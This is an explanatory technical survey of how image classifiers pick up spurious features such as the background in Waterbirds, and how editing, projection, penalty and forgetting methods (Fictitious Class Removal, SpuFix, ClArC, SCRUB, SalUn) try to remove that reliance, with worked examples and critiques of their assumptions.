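# Evaluating machine unlearning of spurious class-correlated features in image classifiers

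## What is a spurious feature, and what does it mean to unlearn one?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, which it learns to do from pictures that people have labelled. A spurious feature is something visible that often appears with a class in those training pictures but does not define it, such as the lake behind a duck. A core feature, such as the duck's shape, does define the class. Unlearning a spurious feature means changing a classifier that already relies on it, so that it recognises ducks by their shape instead of by the lake.

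The standard example is the Waterbirds data set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

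Each of these four combinations of class and spurious feature is a group. The background matches the bird's class in 95% of the 4,795 training images, called aligned images, and points to the wrong class in the other 240, called conflicting images. The test set was designed to remove this correlation. It has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024). Sagawa's team trained a classifier in the ordinary way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy in its worst group was only 60.0%.

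### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training, or ERM (empirical risk minimisation), adjusts a network to make its average error on the training pictures as small as possible. That average doesn't distinguish between predictions based on the bird and predictions based on the background. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), 98.4% of the training pictures with land behind the bird show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with water show a waterbird. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly.

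The background is probably also easier to learn. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used two-part images called Dominoes to test how networks treat easy and hard cues. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows a harder image, such as a car or a truck, that defines the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the network relied on the digit alone and had 0% accuracy in the worst group, where the digit did not match the class.

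The Waterbirds figures of Sagawa and colleagues suggest a similar order of learning. After one pass through the training images, their network classified 86.2% of them correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the set, which may partly explain the low figure. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 240 conflicting ones, but still misclassified four in ten new images from the worst group. Apparently it had fitted the exceptions one by one without changing the rule it applied to new images.

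The network may still have learned to recognize the bird. All its layers except the last compute a representation of the image, a vector *h*. In ResNet-50, the network used in most of these experiments, *h* has 2,048 numbers. The last layer, called the head, uses *h* to compute a score for each class, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where each class has its own weights *w* and constant *b*. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

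Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their own rebuild of Waterbirds, then tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with scenery to 93.7% without it, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. For a network trained without any images whose background conflicted with the bird, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The class scores for a composite image were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background alone. When the bird and background conflict, their scores favour different classes, and the classifier errs if the background's contribution is larger.

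This finding has limits. The networks in the Waterbirds experiment had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they did not have to learn what birds look like from a few thousand pictures. In the hardest version of Dominoes, with cars and trucks below and a digit that always matched the class, the core feature was no longer easy to recover from the representation. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason: ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Errors on unfamiliar backgrounds also do not always come from a learned link. The network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 75.2% in its worst group when tested on images with scenery, although it could not have learned to link water with a class.

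### The other test beds

CelebA and SpuCoDogs are among four other data sets that recur in work on unlearning. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits; the class is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender. SpuCoDogs shows small dogs mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. It is part of SpuCo, a software package whose animal pictures come from ImageNet, so the backgrounds are real. On the full animal set, which also includes birds, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports that ordinary training reaches 80.3% accuracy on average but 8.3% in the worst group. The problem therefore also occurs in images that were not made by pasting birds onto forest backgrounds.

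MetaShift is a small set of photographs of cats and dogs near different objects. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives its counts. The last data set, ISIC, holds photographs of skin lesions. *Discover and Cure* lists rulers, ink markings, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners among their spurious features. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) added a spurious feature they could control by putting date stamps on training pictures, more often on those of melanomas than on those of other lesions. They then ran every test picture through the classifier with and without a stamp, so any difference between the two answers must come from the stamp.

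| Data set | Spurious feature | Aligned training images | Conflicting training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 3,498 landbirds on land; 1,057 waterbirds on water | 184 landbirds on water; 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA, full | gender | 66,874 non-blond men; 22,880 blond women | 71,629 non-blond women; 1,387 blond men |
| CelebA in Lu and Ji | gender | 6,687 non-blond men; 2,300 blond women | 7,162 non-blond women; 138 blond men |
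| SpuCoDogs | indoors or outdoors | 10,000 small dogs indoors; 10,000 big dogs outdoors | 500 small dogs outdoors; 500 big dogs indoors |
| MetaShift | nearby object | cats: 231 with a sofa, 380 with a bed; dogs: 145 with a bench, 367 with a bike | none |

These terms do not fit two of the datasets well. In CelebA, non-blond women count as conflicting even though they are the largest group, because 24.2% of women are blond, compared with 2.0% of men. In MetaShift, no image conflicts with the training pattern, because the test animals (201 cats and 259 dogs) all appear with a shelf, which is absent from the training set. A good result on MetaShift therefore shows that the classifier copes without its usual cue, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would resist a misleading one.

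### From forgetting data to forgetting an association

The term machine unlearning comes from a different problem, data privacy. Privacy rules can require a model's owner to delete a person's data, but a network already trained on that data is still influenced by it. Later papers usually trace the idea to Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) and to *Machine Unlearning* (2021) by Bourtoule and colleagues. The training data consist of a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else.

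*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) divides unlearning into exact and approximate methods. Exact unlearning aims to retrain efficiently on the retain set. Approximate unlearning alters the existing network to make it as hard as possible to distinguish from one that never saw the forget set. Some older classifiers store their training examples and compare new images with them, so deleting an example is enough to unlearn it. In a neural network, every example affects the same weights, which makes unlearning much harder.

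Researchers have since extended unlearning from single samples to whole classes, and then to concepts, which are features that may appear in many classes. Lu and Ji go further with association unlearning, which disables the learned link between a class and a spurious feature while preserving the classifier's ability to recognise the class. For example, the classifier may still recognise both waterbirds and water, but it must no longer infer one from the other.

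The original definition of unlearning is hard to apply to a spurious feature. If the forget set is the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water, the remaining images include 184 with a water background, all of landbirds, so a network retrained on them could learn that water means landbird. If the forget set is all 4,555 aligned images, every landbird in the remaining 240 is on water and every waterbird is on land. In both cases the influence of the forget set is gone, as the definition requires, but a link between background and class remains, in the opposite direction.

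To break the link between bird type and background, a forget set would have to leave equal numbers of each bird type on both backgrounds, for instance 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each. Training a new model on the remaining images is called balanced retraining. In this example, it would remove the link but leave only 480 images for training, a tenth of the original set.

### Unreadable, unused or unlinked

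Papers on the subject tend to run together three outcomes that are worth keeping apart.

The feature may be unreadable, meaning that the representation *h* no longer contains information about whether the background is land or water. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations to predict the background.

The feature may be unused, meaning that the head does not use it to distinguish the classes. Let *u* be the concept direction for water, along which pictures with and without water differ in representation space. The head does not use water if (*w*<sub>waterbird</sub> − *w*<sub>landbird</sub>) · *u* = 0, because shifting *h* along *u* then does not change the difference between the two scores.

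Alternatively, unlearning may unlink the class from the feature, so that water in an image no longer makes the model more likely to predict "waterbird". Taken literally, association unlearning requires only that the model lose this link and still recognise the birds.

If each condition held perfectly, unreadable would imply unused, because a head cannot use information the representation lacks, and unused would imply unlinked, because a background with no effect cannot favour a class. The reverse implications do not hold. A head can ignore information that is in the representation, and a classifier can use the background without linking it to a class. For example, suppose white and dark birds are equally common on land and on water, and a classifier predicts "waterbird" only for white birds on land and dark birds on water. Every prediction depends on the background, but water by itself does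 not make either prediction more likely.

A classifier can rely much less on a spurious feature even though its representation still encodes that feature. The ResNet-50 that Lu and Ji trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way put 53.2% of the conflicting test pictures into the class associated with the background. Retraining the head on balanced data lowered this share, the shortcut error rate, to 17.2%. A linear probe could predict the background from the ordinary network's representation with 85.0% accuracy, even within a single class. Retraining the head does not change the representation, so the background remained just as easy to predict from it.

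To test whether the link was gone, Lu and Ji tripled the part of each picture's representation associated with the background and passed the result to the same head. The shortcut error rate rose to 55.4%. A network from balanced retraining had started at 17.3%, nearly the same rate as the first classifier, but its rate fell to 10.3% under the same treatment. Measuring errors only on ordinary test pictures would not have revealed this difference.

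The treatment is severe enough to expose even a small weight that a head still places on the background. The retrained network got only 50.3% right in its worst group, which is about chance, while the network with the new head got 81.3%. On these figures, balanced retraining comes closer to unlinking the background but is worse at preserving the class.

### Is a spurious feature always harmful?

Some features are clearly spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognizing the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the image. For less obvious cases, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) offers a practical test that uses real photographs containing the feature but not the object. If the classifier still predicts the class, the feature is harmful. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*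 (2025) gives the example of a bird feeder with no bird, which classifiers label as a hummingbird.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) argues for keeping such features. It calls a feature unstable if its relation to the class changes from one setting to another, and argues that an unstable feature can still be informative within each setting. In its simplest example, a classifier must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour is a better predictor during training, but its relation to the label changes in other settings.

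The method first classifies unlabelled pictures from the new setting by shape. These guesses are often wrong, but the errors are unrelated to colour, so with enough pictures the method can use them to estimate how colour relates to class in the new setting. It corrects this estimate for the known error rate, then adds the evidence from colour to the evidence from shape. Accuracy in the new setting rose from 70.6% to 88.1%. The proof requires that shape relates to class in the same way in every setting, that shape is informative in the new setting, and that shape and colour are independent once the class is known. The method also did well in one synthetic test that broke the last condition, though the paper only partly explains why.

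Hakemi and colleagues cite this work in support when they call spuriousness "a subjective notion". They point out that in typical photographs a bird over the sea may well be a seagull, so a classifier that uses the sea as a cue will do better. They therefore gave their editing method an adjustable rate that lets the user weaken a feature's influence by any chosen amount. The best rate differed between Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift.

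The seagull argument is weaker than the one it borrows from because it assumes that gulls and sea will still go together wherever the classifier is used. Eastwood and colleagues warn against using an unstable feature in the same way everywhere, and instead relearn its meaning in each new setting. How much to remove therefore depends on where the classifier will be used, and a classifier for a coastal bird survey can keep more of the sea than one for a city park. The choice of outcome also matters, because the meaning of the background can be relearned only while the representation still contains it. An edit that made the background unreadable would permanently prevent this relearning, while an edit to the head would not.

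## How can editing a weight or a direction stop a classifier using the feature?

If a classifier's representation *h* already encodes the bird's shape, the classifier may not need to learn anything new. It may be enough to change how the head turns *h* into class scores, so that water no longer raises the score for "waterbird". Some editing methods change a single weight in the head, while others limit one component of a class score or remove a direction from *h*. All of these methods require first finding where the network encodes the spurious feature, which is much of the difficulty.

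### Finding the weight

Fictitious Class Removal changes one weight. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning*, another version of their paper on single-weight editing. They observe that a classifier could learn to recognise water just as it learns to recognise waterbirds, so they treat water as a class and apply a method for deleting classes. The class is fictitious because the original classifier has no output for it.

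The user first copies the trained classifier, replaces the copy's last layer with one that has the spurious feature among its classes, and trains only that layer on images labelled for the feature. For Waterbirds, the copy would learn to tell water from land. Because the other layers are frozen, the copy and the original compute the same *h*, so a neuron (one entry of *h*) that helps the copy recognise water is also an input to the original head.

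The method then scores every connection between a neuron and an output in the copy's last layer. For each class *c* it adds up the neuron's activation over all images of that class, which gives *A*<sub>c</sub>. It also adds up the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly the error on an image would respond to a small change in the connection's weight, which gives *G*<sub>c</sub>. The score of the connection for class *c* is

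*S*<sub>c</sub> = (*H*(*G*) / *H*(*A*)) · *G*<sub>c</sub> · *A*<sub>c</sub>

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread over the classes. It is zero if one class accounts for everything and highest if all classes have equal shares. The activation entropy is in the denominator because a neuron that is active for only one class helps to identify that class. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, so the more selective neuron scores about twice as high if all else is equal. The gradient entropy is in the numerator because, the paper argues, a connection with large gradients from many classes must help to distinguish all of them.

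The score uses both activations and gradients, but with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of a last-layer weight for one image is already the neuron's activation multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. The score therefore counts activation twice, which favours neurons that are strongly active on most images. The score also includes activation entropy, which counteracts this. In the paper's digit experiment, the full score picked better connections than a score using only activations and gradients.

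The last step applies the result to the original classifier. The best connection in the copy leads to the output for water, which the original does not have, so only the choice of neuron can be reused. The edit must change the weight from that neuron to a real class. The method is described as "editing just a single weight" in the abstract but as editing one weight per class in the discussion of results, which would mean two edits in a classifier with two classes.

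### What the new weight does

Let *w* be the vector of weights for one class and *w*<sub>j</sub> the weight to be changed. Hakemi and colleagues replace it with

*f*(*w*<sub>j</sub>) = −(‖*w*‖² − *w*<sub>j</sub>² + 1) / *w*<sub>j</sub>

The formula comes from geometry. The equation *s* = *w* · *h* + *b* describes a plane in a space with one axis for each neuron and one for the score *s*. The vector (*w*, −1) is perpendicular to this plane. If all other weights stay the same, *f*(*w*<sub>j</sub>) is the only new value for the weight *w*<sub>j</sub> that makes the new plane perpendicular to the old one.

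Suppose *h* has only two entries, one for water and one for the shape of a waterbird, and the weights for "waterbird" are *w* = (2, 1). Then ‖*w*‖² = 5, and the new weight for water is −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1. The old normal vector is (2, 1, −1) and the new one is (−1, 1, −1). Their dot product is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the planes are perpendicular, as intended.

Making the planes perpendicular does not nullify the weight's effect on the classification, although the paper presents it as doing so. Each unit of water added 2 to the waterbird score before the edit and subtracts 1 after it. If the landbird score does not depend on the same neuron, water now counts against "waterbird" half as strongly as it used to count for it. Only a weight of zero would make the waterbird score independent of the neuron.

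The method's adjustable neutralisation rate *r*, between 0 and 1, mixes the new weight with the old one:

*f*<sub>r</sub>(*w*<sub>j</sub>) = *r* · *f*(*w*<sub>j</sub>) + (1 − *r*) · *w*<sub>j</sub>

In the example, the weight equals 2 − 3*r*. It falls to 1 at *r* = 1/3, reaches zero at *r* = 2/3, and is negative beyond that. "Full neutralisation" at *r* = 1 therefore overshoots the point where the feature has no effect.

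In a real network, a much smaller rate brings the weight to zero. The weight reaches zero at *r* = *w*<sub>j</sub>² / (‖*w*‖² + 1), and in a ResNet-50 ‖*w*‖² is a sum over 2,048 weights, so one weight usually makes up a tiny part of it. On MetaShift, the best rate was 0.0199. At that rate, the edit reverses the weight's sign unless the weight's square is more than about 2% of ‖*w*‖², some 40 times the average weight's share.

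A reversed weight could still help, because other neurons probably respond to the background too. Their weights are unchanged, so a negative weight on one neuron can offset what the others add. This cancellation would work only for images in which those neurons' activations rise and fall together. Hakemi and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst group declines once *r* passes its best value, because a different group, which had relied more on the removed feature, becomes the worst. Very high rates eventually corrupt the model. One would expect both results if the edit turns a cue for a class into a cue against it.

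The formula also depends on the overall scale of the head's weights, which doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. Multiplying all the weights and constants in a head by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same. Yet the formula gives a new weight of −5.05 for both *w* = (20, 10) and *w* = (0.2, 0.1). On the original scale, that is about −0.5 in the first case and −50.5 in the second, instead of −1. This happens because the 1 in the numerator, which comes from the score axis, doesn't scale with the weights. The same value of *r* can therefore produce very different edits in two networks that classify every image alike.

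Overshooting does little harm when the goal is to delete an entire class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the full replacement cut accuracy on the deleted class to almost zero without lowering accuracy on the others. A large negative weight would have this effect, because it keeps the class's score low whenever the neuron is active. Removing a spurious feature is harder, because the classifier must still recognise the class.

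### The labels and images behind the edit

Fictitious Class Removal also scored well on the spurious-feature benchmarks, but it needs group labels to choose *r*, although the paper's comparison table lists it as using none for training or validation. Hakemi and colleagues choose *r* where the gap between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy is smallest, and computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing each image's group. Only this one number depends on the labels, so a small labelled set might be enough. Still, the fair comparison is with methods that use group labels for validation, and the images used to choose *r* must be separate from the test images.

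Training the copy also requires someone to label which images show the feature. If the same images already have class labels, the two sets of labels together identify each image's group.

The paper gives 202,599 as the number of CelebA images used to train the copy's last layer. That is the whole data set, made up of 162,770 training images and 39,829 set aside for validation and testing. The table may list the size of the data set rather than the number of images used. If the last layer was trained on all 202,599 images, the test images helped to select the neuron. The selection doesn't use hair colour, so the effect on test accuracy may be small, but the test would no longer be independent of the edit. Repeating the selection with only the training images would resolve this doubt.

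The paper defines *r* as a number between 0 and 1 but gives the best values for Waterbirds and CelebA as 13 and 65, so anyone who repeats the experiments will also need to work out the units of *r*.

The rate may be higher on CelebA because gender, the spurious feature, is harder to isolate there. When Hakemi and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions, the spurious features formed more separate clusters in Waterbirds and MetaShift than in CelebA, where they were intertwined with other features. Changing a single neuron's weight to suppress gender would then also affect the other features that neuron responds to.

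### Limiting one component of a class score

A component that combines many neurons may isolate the feature better. SpuFix, the editing method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, finds such components separately for each class. It multiplies each entry of *h* by the corresponding weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most among the training images of the class. The score for an image becomes

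*s* = constant + *α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *α*<sub>l</sub> is the amount that component *l* adds, compared with the average training image of the class. In the hummingbird class of ImageNet, for instance, one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images.

A person decides which components are spurious. The researchers reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, the labeller saw the five training images with the highest values, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and a synthetic image made by altering a grey image to increase the component. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly lay outside the class object. This work took about 13 hours. A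 second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

For each spurious component, SpuFix then subtracts max(*α*<sub>l</sub>, 0) from the score. If a feeder adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix removes those 3 points. If the component lowers the score, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. The edit therefore cannot make a feeder count against "hummingbird", whereas changing a weight too far could.

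Because *α*<sub>l</sub> is relative to the class average, the effect depends on how common the feature is. Suppose one component carries the whole feature, and the feature adds *D* points to the class score. If 15% of the class's training images have the feature, an image with it lies 0.85*D* above the average and an image without it lies 0.15*D* below. SpuFix removes the 0.85*D*, which is most of the advantage. But 95% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds are on water, so an image with water lies only 0.05*D* above the class average, and SpuFix would remove a twentieth of the advantage. On this reasoning, the method suits features that appear in a minority of a class's images.

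The researchers tested SpuFix on their photographs of features without the class object, 75 for each of 100 features. They used AUC to measure how well the predicted probability of the class separated these photographs from genuine test images of the class. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine image receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen photograph of the feature alone, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the ResNet-50 in which they had found the components, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%.

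These photographs favour the method somewhat, because the researchers used the same *α* values to find them. They also tested both networks on 30 photographs of feeders, Venetian-style canals and buildings, and US flags, collected without an automatic filter. The original network assigned 21 of them to the associated class (hummingbird, gondola or flagpole), and the edited network assigned 7. The sample is small, but it suggests that the improvement isn't due only to how they chose the images.

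Users can transfer SpuFix to other ImageNet classifiers without new labels. For each spurious component, they find the direction in the new network whose values vary most closely with *α* over the training images of the class, then remove its positive contribution in the same way. The gains are smaller than in the original network. The mean AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 for a ConvNeXt-L and from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5, a more accurate network. Neither network's accuracy changed. A direction found by matching may capture only part of what the new network uses.

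### Removing a direction from the representation

SpuFix changes the scores of selected classes, whereas projection changes *h* itself before any score is computed. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced projection as part of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

They first train a linear classifier to separate the representations of images with and without the feature. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction *v*. The projective version of the method, P-ClArC, then replaces *h* with

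*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*

where *z* is the average representation of images without the feature. The first subtraction removes whatever amount of the feature the image has, and the last term puts back the amount that is typical of images without it. Every image therefore ends up with the same value along *v*.

If the head receives *h*′ directly, the projection is equivalent to changing the weights from *w* to *w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *v*)*v* and adjusting the constant. With *w* = (2, 1) and *v* = (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1), so the weight for water drops from 2 to 0 and the weight for the bird stays at 1. This meets the condition for an unused feature along *v* for all classes at once. It requires no training beyond finding *v* and has no rate to tune.

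The method assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the direction for water is partly also the direction for webbed feet, the projection removes some of the feet too. An error in estimating *v* has a similar effect. Suppose the true direction for water is (1, 0) but the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6 between them. The new weights are (0.8, −0.6). Water keeps 40% of its former weight, and the shape of a waterbird now lowers the score for "waterbird".

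That is a bad case, because the whole error points towards the core feature. If the error points in a third direction that the head did not use, the weight for the bird stays at 1, but the weight for water falls only from 2 to 1.28. An imprecise direction can therefore leave most of the reliance on water in place even when it doesn't damage the core feature.

### How accurate is the direction?

Cosines as low as 0.6 occur in practice. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) inserted artefacts into images so that they could compare each estimated direction with the change the artefact caused in the representation. They put timestamps on ImageNet photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands from a data set for estimating bone age, and hid a message in the least significant bits of ISIC images. In a VGG-16 network, the directions from support vector machines and other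 regression-based classifiers had an average cosine below 0.6 with the true change.

A classifier gives a poor direction because the direction that best separates two sets of points need not lead from one set to the other. For example, if two neurons share the same noise, the classifier can use a neuron unrelated to the artefact to cancel the noise in the other. Dreyer and colleagues instead use the signal-CAV, which measures how each neuron varies with the feature. It adds up (*h* − mean of *h*) · (*t* − mean of *t*) over the images, where *t* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The signal-CAV's cosine with the true change was above 0.9. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise found that correcting a network with such directions reduced its sensitivity to artefacts the most.

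The signal-CAV has its own weakness, which is that it mixes in the core feature when the spurious feature is correlated with the class. For a binary feature, it points along the difference between the average *h* with the feature and the average *h* without it. In the Waterbirds training set, the share of waterbirds is about 84 percentage points higher on water than on land. If bird type and background contribute additively to *h*, the difference between the averages is the full effect of water plus about 84% of the effect of changing a landbird into a waterbird. Projecting out that direction would remove much of the core feature.

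The remedy is to compare images within one class, as Anders and colleagues do in a simplified two-dimensional example. For waterbirds, the estimate then depends largely on the 56 conflicting images, each of which needs a group label.

### Penalising the direction during further training

Projection affects every class, which can be a drawback if the feature is spurious for one class and useful for another. Dreyer and colleagues also object to an earlier ClArC variant, A-ClArC, which continues training with the feature added to every image's representation, so that the feature no longer distinguishes the classes. This encourages the network only indirectly to ignore the feature and may leave some of its reliance in place. Their method, RR-ClArC (for "right reason"), penalises that reliance directly.

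It continues training with the usual classification error plus a penalty,

*L* = (∇*s* · *v*)²

where ∇*s* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the representation. The product ∇*s* · *v* is the rate at which the score changes when the representation moves a little along *v*, so the penalty is zero if a small change in the amount of water makes no difference. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. All layers up to the one where *v* was measured stay frozen, since *v* would otherwise cease to be the direction for water.

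With several classes, the penalty applies to a weighted sum of their scores. If all the weights are 1, opposite effects can cancel. For example, if moving along *v* raises the waterbird score by 2 and lowers the landbird score by 2, the penalty is zero, although the gap between the scores has changed by 4. Dreyer and colleagues therefore randomly set each weight to 1 or −1 for every image. Half the time the two weights have different signs and the penalty is 4² = 16, so the average penalty is 8, which pushes training to reduce both effects. To correct a single class, the user gives that class a weight of 1 and all others 0.

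For a linear head, ∇*s* is the class's weight vector *w*, and a strong penalty pushes *w* · *v* towards zero, as projection does. Unlike projection, the penalty lets the remaining weights adapt at the same time, so the head may come to rely more on the bird. It may also keep using the background, because the penalty covers only *v* and using the background still reduces the classification error if most training images are aligned. If the network encodes water along several directions, further training could shift weight from *v* to one of the others. Networks with several layers after the frozen part have a further problem, because the gradient describes only small changes. A score can be flat near the training images and still respond to a large change.

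Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the three data sets with added artefacts and on CelebA, where their network used collars as evidence against blond hair. They trained each network for ten more passes through the data. Heatmaps for VGG-16 showed that RR-ClArC reduced the influence of the artefacts most reliably. An older method, which penalises attention to marked areas of the image, worked for timestamps and collars but tended to fail for brightness and the hidden message, which have no particular location. These heatmaps are limited evidence because, as Anders and colleagues had already pointed out, a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Anders and colleagues concluded that adding a penalty to the training objective does not guarantee a real correction.

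### Conditional edits and later tests

Both projection and the penalty change how the classifier treats all images, including those without the feature. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) makes the projection depend on the image. Its method, R-ClArC, uses a condition to select which known artefacts to suppress, then projects out only their directions. A melanoma photograph without a ruler can thus pass through unchanged, which protects any medically relevant information that lies along the direction for rulers. If the condition misses an artefact, that artefact keeps its full influence. The approach is also less useful for Waterbirds, where every image has a land or water background and there is no obvious group to leave alone.

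In an independent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) reimplemented P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and tested them with little data and a very strong link between feature and class. They also tested two established methods that do not use explanations of the network's behaviour, and a newer method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered images to the training data. The explanation-based methods, including the two ClArC methods, generally did better than the established ones, but Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation gave the most consistent improvement.

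Of the five methods, only Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation works without group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore ran the other four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. This tool groups images by their heatmaps so that a person can spot those the network classifies by an artefact, but it had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. So an edit that needs no retraining can still require someone to label images by hand.

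Delzer and Bender found that tuning was unreliable because their validation images had the same strong link as the training images, so the conflicting groups were tiny there too. In a group of ten validation images, one image changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. The neutralisation rate in Fictitious Class Removal is vulnerable to the same problem, because a few images could determine whether the edited weight ends up positive or negative.

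## How do forgetting algorithms and retraining remove the feature?

The edits described so far require finding the weight or direction that encodes the feature. Forgetting algorithms skip this search. They adjust the trained classifier's weights until it behaves as if it had learned nothing from a given set of data, called the forget set. Researchers developed these algorithms mainly for privacy, so they need some adaptation to target a spurious feature. Other methods retrain all or part of the network so that the feature becomes less useful.

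### Raising the error on the forget set

Ordinary training moves the weights *θ* in small steps that lower the error. Gradient ascent steps the other way, using only the forget set:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇*L*<sub>f</sub>

where *L*<sub>f</sub> is the average error on the forget set and *η* is the step size. This isn't quite ordinary training in reverse. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the score of the labelled class has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives that class. Ordinary training slows down as *p* approaches 1, but gradient ascent speeds up as *p* falls. A waterbird with *p* = 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, but once *p* is down to 0.1 the push is 0.9. Nothing in the rule stops this, so a long run can ruin the classifier for every image.

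NegGrad+ adds the retain set as a counterweight. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned the classifier on both sets and reversed the gradient only for the forget set. The update can take the form

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇(*L*<sub>f</sub> − *α* *L*<sub>r</sub>)

where *L*<sub>r</sub> is the error on the retain set and *α* sets how strongly the update protects it.

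Random labelling gives each image in the forget set a randomly chosen wrong label and then trains the classifier as usual. With ten classes, the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so the classifier becomes unsure about these images. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so forgetting a waterbird on water means training the classifier to call it a landbird.

### Moving away from a teacher

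Kurmanji's team also introduced SCRUB, which uses two copies of the trained classifier. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *d*, which is zero when both copies give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The student minimises

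*α* · (mean *d* on the retain set) + *γ* · *L*<sub>r</sub> − (mean *d* on the forget set)

where *α* and *γ* are adjustable weights. Training on all three terms at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set, which raises *d*, and a pass through the retain set, which lowers *d* and *L*<sub>r</sub>. It ends with extra passes through the retain set to repair any damage.

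Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on a problem that suits forgetting, because the forget set contained the whole cause of the confusion between two classes and nothing worth keeping. They took five classes of CIFAR-10, with 100 training images each, and swapped the labels of half the images in two of the classes. A ResNet trained on this set misclassified 56.0% of the test images from those two classes. After SCRUB was used to forget the 100 mislabelled images, the error fell to 19.0%, compared with 24.0% for a network retrained without them.

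### Choosing which weights to change

NegGrad+ and SCRUB can change every weight in the network. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restricts the update to weights that matter for the forget set. It computes the gradient of *L*<sub>f</sub> for each weight and selects the weights whose gradient magnitude is at least a threshold. The default threshold is the median, which selects about half the weights. SalUn then applies random labelling to the selected weights, with an added term for the error on the retain set, and leaves the others unchanged.

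When forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, SalUn differed from a retrained network by an average of 1.15 percentage points across four measures, compared with 7.15 points for random labelling without the mask. But those images shared no distinguishing feature. If the forget set consists of waterbirds on water, weights that respond to the bird also affect the error, so the mask will probably include them along with those that respond to water.

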